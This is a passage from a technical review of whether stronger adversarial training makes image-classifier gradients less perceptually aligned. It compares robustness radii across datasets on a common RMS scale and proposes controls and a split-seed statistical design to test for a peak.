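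The distance between dataset images is also a poor guide to how much an image must change before people see a different class. The changes of 25/255 that fooled people on CIFAR-10 are smaller than r because the dataset doesn't contain the altered images. People also changed their labels for some MNIST digits at 0.3, which is again below r. A network trained at such a radius could be perfectly accurate on the dataset and still ignore real changes of class.

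These distances can't be used directly to locate the excessive regime in the sweeps by Srinivas and colleagues, because their adversarial training used the ℓ2 norm. Two CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 could have an ℓ2 distance anywhere from 0.212 to 11.7, depending on how many pixel values differ. Locating the regime would require measuring the distances in ℓ2 and comparing half the smallest one with the radii at which accuracy and similarity fall.

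### Agreement between attack steps

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) uses "gradient alignment" to mean the cosine between the loss gradients at successive steps of an attack, rather than perceptual alignment. Durgule trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, either without attacks or with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.1 or 0.2, and then measured this cosine during a 20-step attack on each network, using 3,000 test images that the network classified correctly. The study reports that the cosine fell as training became stronger.

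| Training radius | First-step cosine | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 0.1 | Accuracy under attack at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.758 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The cosine compares a network's gradient with another gradient of the same network a short distance away, so it measures how quickly the direction changes, not whether the gradient looks like anything recognizable. A two-class linear classifier with random weights would score 1, because its loss gradient always points the same way for a given label, even though the gradient looks like static. The ordinary network's cosine started at a moderate level, so the three settings seem to suggest a peak at 0.1, but a peak in this cosine would not show that perceptual alignment peaks there.

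The result still matters for measurements at single images, because if the gradient turns sharply within one step of 0.025 per pixel value, the gradient at the original image may represent its surroundings poorly. Averaging over nearby points could represent them better. Durgule suggests that training at the larger radius may have flattened the loss surface, which would fit the explanation based on very small gradients. But the network trained at 0.2 remained accurate and was the more robust of the two, so its low cosine isn't a sign that training failed.

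### Controls that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different response to a change in the experiment.

| Possible cause of the decline | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished or stalled training | Increase the strength gradually, keep the learning rate fixed and train until the loss settles | Accuracy and similarity recover at the same strength |
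| Too little capacity | Use wider networks throughout the sweep | The decline begins at a greater strength |
| Too few training images | Add images and compare robust accuracy on training and test images | The gap narrows and the decline begins later |
| Noise in a very short gradient | Average the gradients of networks with different seeds | Similarity recovers without retraining |
| Class-changing perturbations | Ask people to label the adversarial examples from training | Their labels begin to change near the similarity peak |
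| Less sensitivity than the Bayes optimal classifier | Use synthetic images with known class probabilities | Sensitivity to informative directions falls below the Bayes value as similarity declines |

Several of these causes could operate together. For instance, if limited capacity caused part of the decline and class-changing perturbations caused the rest, a wider network might delay the decline without removing it.

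Only the synthetic images would test the full claim directly. One could fit a mixture of Gaussians to the photographs of each class, draw new images from it and compute the exact class probabilities with Bayes' rule. The same formula gives the Bayes optimal gradient, so the experiment wouldn't need a diffusion model. One would then train a sweep of networks on these images and compare each network's logit differences with the true ones, direction by direction. Images from a Gaussian mixture lack much of the texture and structure of photographs, so a peak there would show that excessive robustness can cause a peak, but not that it caused the one on CIFAR-10.

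Examining the existing CIFAR-10 networks could narrow the possible explanations. Their final training losses, gradient lengths and accuracies for each class would show whether the most strongly trained networks had failed to fit the data, become nearly constant or stopped predicting particular classes.

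## How can peaks be compared across datasets, and how can one be tested?

The same ε can be stronger on one dataset than on another, even with the same norm and pixel scale, because an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a much larger change per pixel on a small image than on a large one. If the studies that found no decline used weaker training than those that found one, they may have stopped before the peak.

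### Radii on a common scale

A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε, spread over d pixel values, changes them by a root-mean-square (RMS) amount of

ε / √d

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, an RMS change of 0.01 means that a typical value moves by 1% of that range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the largest ℓ2 radius that Kim and colleagues used on it, 0.8 on this scale, is an RMS change of 0.014. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 5 gives 0.013 and a radius of 8 gives 0.021. By this measure, a radius of 5 on the larger image is slightly weaker than a radius of 0.8 on the smaller one.

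Margeloiu and colleagues preferred radii of 3 to 5 for skin-lesion images of this size, which correspond to RMS values of 0.008 to 0.013. They recommend ε = 4 for images of about 50,000 pixels, scaled in proportion to input size. If size means width, this agrees with the RMS rule and gives ε of about 0.57 for CIFAR-10. If it means the number of pixels, it gives 0.08, about a seventh as large.

The networks in the full-size ImageNet sweep come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) by Salman and colleagues, where the largest ℓ2 radius is 5, again 0.013.

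The table lists the sweeps that compared gradients, or images made by following gradients, with image content or human judgement. For ℓ∞ attacks, the table gives the radius, which is an upper limit on the RMS change.

| Sweep | Strongest setting, pixels from 0 to 1 | RMS change | Measure | Decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Given only on plot axes | Not stated | Score similarity | Yes |
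| Srinivas and colleagues, ImageNet-64x64 | Given only on plot axes | Not stated | Score similarity | Yes |
| Srinivas and colleagues, full-size ImageNet | ℓ2, up to 5 | 0.013 | Score similarity | No |
| Kim and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.8 | 0.014 | Distance from manifold; retraining scores | No, but one retraining score had no clear rise |
| Kim and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 0.010 at most | Distance from manifold | No |
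| Kim and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.2 as printed, probably 0.02 | 0.2 or 0.02 at most | Retraining scores | No |
| Kim and colleagues, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | ℓ2, 2 | 0.071 | Distance from manifold | No |
| Kim and colleagues, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 0.1 at most | Distance from manifold | No |
| Margeloiu and colleagues, skin lesions | ℓ2, 9 | 0.023 | Maps judged by eye | Yes, from about 8 |
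| Gong and colleagues, birds | ℓ2, about 1.2 | 0.0015 | Overlap with expert gaze | Yes, at the last setting |
| Gong and colleagues, Imagenette | ℓ∞, about 0.023 | 0.023 at most | DiffROAR | Yes, after about 0.002 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, birds | 2, norm and scale not stated | Unknown | Finding the bird | Yes, after 0.5 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.031 at most | Gradients judged by eye | No |
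| Gaziv and colleagues, photographs | ℓ2, 10, if pixels run from 0 to 1 | 0.026 | Human categorisation | Yes for disruption, not clearly for a chosen category |
| Kaur and colleagues, ImageNet | Training noise, σ = 1.00 | 1.00 | Generated images judged by eye | No |

The figures for Gong and colleagues are approximate, because converting from their standardised pixel values assumes that one standard deviation is about 0.23 of the pixel range.

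### Did the rising curves stop too early?

Two of the sweeps may well have stopped too early to show a decline. The full-size ImageNet sweep ends at 0.013, the upper end of the range in which the skin-lesion maps looked clearest, and those maps became very noisy only at 0.021. The ℓ2 sweep on CIFAR-10 by Kim and colleagues ends at 0.014 and would have needed a radius of about 1.1 to reach 0.021.

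A short range of training strengths can't explain every rising curve, though. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Kim and colleagues trained at strengths up to 0.071, more than three times the strength at which the skin-lesion maps deteriorated, and stronger training still brought the adversarial examples closer to the manifold. Closeness to the manifold may keep improving after the visual quality of the gradients begins to fall, or it may take much stronger training to degrade gradients on high-contrast digits than on photographs of skin.

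The declines also begin at different strengths. DiffROAR on Imagenette was lower at an RMS change of 0.012 than at 0.002, whereas the skin-lesion maps were near their best at 0.012. Both studies used images of 224 by 224 pixels, so image size doesn't explain the difference. The studies also differed in measure, task and attack norm, and converting to RMS doesn't fully account for the difference in norm.

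### Where the conversion misleads

An average can hide large changes to a few pixels. At ε = 5, an ℓ2 attack can move 25 pixel values from 0 to 1, enough to turn eight RGB pixels from black to white. That could erase a small but decisive detail, even though the RMS change is only 0.013.

Comparing ℓ2 with ℓ∞ training is also unreliable. Salman and colleagues trained the same ResNet18 design with both norms. Accuracy on clean images was almost the same, at 53.12% for an ℓ2 radius of 3 and 52.49% for an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, but the RMS changes were 0.008 and up to 0.016. Judged by RMS change, an ℓ∞ sweep can therefore look about twice as strong as its effect on clean accuracy suggests.

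This conversion works even less well for training noise. If an output is linear with gradient v, the worst perturbation of ℓ2 length ε changes it by ε‖v‖, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ typically changes it by σ‖v‖. So σ should be compared with ε, not with ε/√d. On that basis, the strongest noise that Kaur and colleagues used, σ = 1.00, resembles an ℓ2 radius of 1, well below the radii of 3 to 5 that gave the clearest skin-lesion maps. Their sweep may also have ended before a peak, although 1.00 is by far the largest strength in the table's RMS column for photographs.

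The conversion works best when a large image is an enlarged copy of a small one. Repeating the pixels of CIFAR-10 images to enlarge them to 224 by 224 multiplies every ℓ2 distance between them by seven and leaves RMS differences unchanged. Real photographs gain fine detail at higher resolution, and a classifier that relies on this detail may be easier to disturb than the RMS change suggests.

### Distance between classes

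A more meaningful axis might be ε divided by half the distance between classes. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives the smallest ℓ2 distance between images of different classes, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The last two columns compare half that distance with the largest ℓ2 radius that Kim and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Smallest distance | Half of it | Largest radius | Radius divided by half the distance |
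|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.03 | 1.52 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.61 | 1.81 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

This supports the suspicion that the CIFAR-10 sweep was too short and confirms that the other two were long enough, at least by this standard. For Tiny ImageNet (64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes), the smallest distance is 5.24. Half that distance is an RMS change of 0.024, compared with 0.033 for CIFAR-10, so the same RMS change covers a larger fraction of the available distance on Tiny ImageNet.

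The smallest distance depends on a single pair of images and shrinks as the dataset grows. For CIFAR-10, the comparison of 10,000 images gave a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.27, but Yang and colleagues found 0.212 among the training images. The median distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in another class would be more stable.

Two datasets can have the same distances between classes and still differ in how hard it is to make a network robust on them. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) scaled ordinary and black-and-white MNIST digits to have the same distances between classes as smoothed digits. Networks were still less robust on the smoothed digits.

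### Lost accuracy

The other candidate is the share of achievable accuracy that robust training has cost:

(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − chance)

A₀ is the standard network's clean accuracy, and A is the robust network's. This axis needs no conversion between norms or image sizes, and it also works for penalties and noise.

Lost accuracy also casts doubt on the idea that the full-size ImageNet sweep ended too early. The ResNet18 of Salman and colleagues lost 35% of its accuracy, falling from 69.79% without robust training to 45.59% at ε = 5. If Srinivas and colleagues included that network, score similarity was still rising after that loss. Such a rise would also be hard to reconcile with the definition of excessive robustness, in which a sharp drop in accuracy accompanies poor alignment. In the bird-localisation study by Aggarwal and colleagues, localisation was best after a loss of 3% and lower after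 a loss of 6.5%. So the peaks are no closer together when measured by lost accuracy than by RMS change.

Accuracy also depends on the architecture. At the same ε of 5, the widest network that Salman and colleagues trained lost only 16%. It is therefore best to report both the lost accuracy and the RMS change for every network.

### Why the highest point is a poor estimate of the peak

Retraining a network with another seed changes its similarity a little, so the highest of several noisy averages is usually above its true value by chance. In a hypothetical sweep with 8 radii and 10 seeds per radius, where the true curve is flat, the highest average is equally likely to fall at any radius. It therefore falls between the smallest and largest radii in 6 cases out of 8. The highest and lowest averages also differ, on average, by about two standard errors of a difference, which is roughly the usual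 threshold for significance. An ordinary test comparing these two points, chosen after looking at the curve, would therefore give a false positive far too often.

A researcher can avoid this by choosing the peak on some seeds and testing it on the others. In the next invented example, the curve does rise and fall. Similarity has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, accuracy declines slowly up to a radius of 3, and the classifier collapses at 4.

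| Radius | Mean similarity, seeds 1–5 | Mean similarity, seeds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.201 | 0.209 |
| 0.25 | 0.287 | 0.281 |
| 0.5 | 0.356 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.402 |
| 1.5 | 0.432 | 0.412 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.402 |
| 4 | 0.331 | 0.339 |

On seeds 1–5, similarity peaks at a radius of 1.5. On seeds 6–10, the similarity at that radius drops from 0.432 to 0.412, as one would expect if the first value was high partly by luck. The standard error of the difference in mean similarity between two radii is 0.02 × √(2/5), or 0.0126, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.86 standard errors.

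Alignment at the chosen radius is higher than at radius 0 by 16 standard errors and higher than at radius 4 by 5.8, so the curve has an interior peak. Both comparisons have to succeed, so the researcher doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. But the classifier collapses at radius 4, so a fall in alignment there isn't surprising. Alignment at the chosen radius is only 0.010, or 0.8 standard errors, higher than at radius 3, where the classifier still works, so these seeds don't show that alignment declines before the collapse.

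Testing the same comparison on all ten seeds, without splitting them, would have given 2.8 standard errors and seemed convincing. The gap between this and the split result comes partly from luck in the first half and partly from testing with only half the seeds. Swapping the halves moves the chosen peak to 2 and gives 2.2 standard errors, which passes. When results are this unstable, the researcher should train more networks and decide beforehand which half to use for choosing the peak. Detecting a true drop of 0.02 in four out of five attempts would require about 14 seeds at each of the two radii.

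The published CIFAR-10 plots allow a rough version of this check. The band around each mean runs from the lowest to the highest of the ten values. If the values are roughly normal, the band is about 3.1 standard deviations wide on average, so the standard error of each mean is about a tenth of the band's width. A drop of more than about 30% of that width would then exceed two standard errors of the difference between two means. Because the plots don't allow a split by seed, a drop only slightly above this level could still be due to choosing the highest point.

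### Testing for a reversal of slope

The two-lines test uses all the radii instead of three. It fits one straight line to the results up to a breakpoint c and another to the results beyond it:

similarity = a + b(ε − c) for ε ≤ c

similarity = a′ + b′(ε − c) for ε > c

An interior peak requires b to be reliably positive and b′ reliably negative. The breakpoint should come from the selection seeds, for the same reason as before.

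Fitting a parabola and looking for its maximum can show a peak that isn't in the data. For example, ε/(1 + ε) never falls as ε increases from 0, yet a parabola fitted to its values at ε = 0, 1, 2, …, 7 peaks at about 5.3. The parabola must curve to fit the steep early rise and the flattening that follows, and because it is symmetrical, it then falls.

In the example, with the breakpoint at 1.5, the slopes on seeds 6–10 are 0.13 and −0.04 per unit of radius. Both are many standard errors from zero, so the two-lines test indicates a reversal. Without radius 4, the second slope shrinks to −0.016 and is no longer reliable. A curve that stays flat until the classifier collapses can pass the test, so researchers should run it once on the full range and once on the radii where accuracy remains acceptable.

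### The design of a decisive sweep

The range of ε should extend until accuracy collapses, because a curve that is still rising at the end of a shorter range might peak later. For ResNet18 on full-size ImageNet, accuracy fell by 7.5 points between ε = 3 and ε = 5. At that rate it would reach chance near ε = 17, so the sweep should go to about 20. On CIFAR-10, a radius of about 2.9 gives the same RMS change as ε = 20 on ImageNet. Wider networks will probably need larger radii.

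A pilot with 12 radii and 3 seeds each would locate the apparent peak and the largest radius with acceptable accuracy. Acceptable accuracy, such as a loss of at most 10%, has to be defined before anyone sees the similarity values. The next stage would train 14 new seeds at each of three radii, namely the apparent peak, the smallest radius and the largest acceptable one. Including the pilot, this takes 78 networks per dataset and architecture, or 468 for three datasets and two architectures. Most of the compute would go to the larger images. The datasets should include CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64x64, because both have shown a decline, and one with human annotations, to connect score similarity to what people see. Training should otherwise follow the same controlled procedure at every radius.

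A study should measure every network at least by score similarity at more than one reference noise level, by tangent fraction and by agreement with human annotations. It must name one of these in advance as the main measure, because each additional measure adds another chance of finding a peak by luck. Robust training may reduce the differences between seeds. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks with different seeds and slightly different training images, and found that adversarial training made the gradient maps within each pair much more alike. The test should therefore allow a different variance at each radius.

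Each measure needs a baseline, such as its value for a random vector, for an untrained network and for a network trained on shuffled labels. For localisation, the baseline could be a box in the middle of the picture. When Gong and colleagues adversarially trained a network on shuffled labels, it gave the same prediction for every image and its gradients were exactly zero. Cosine and tangent fraction are undefined for zero gradients, so when networks are close to collapsing in this way, researchers should report how many gradients are zero and leave them out of the averages instead of scoring them as unaligned.

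Researchers should publish numerical results for every network, along with the norm, pixel scale, image size, seed, clean accuracy and training loss. Salman and colleagues published the accuracy at every radius and released the networks, so anyone can measure their gradients or extend the sweep to larger radii.

If the test finds no decline, the researchers should give a confidence interval for the drop between the apparent peak and the last acceptable radius. An interval from −0.005 to 0.005 would rule out any drop worth explaining, while one from −0.03 to 0.05 would mean the sweep needs more seeds.
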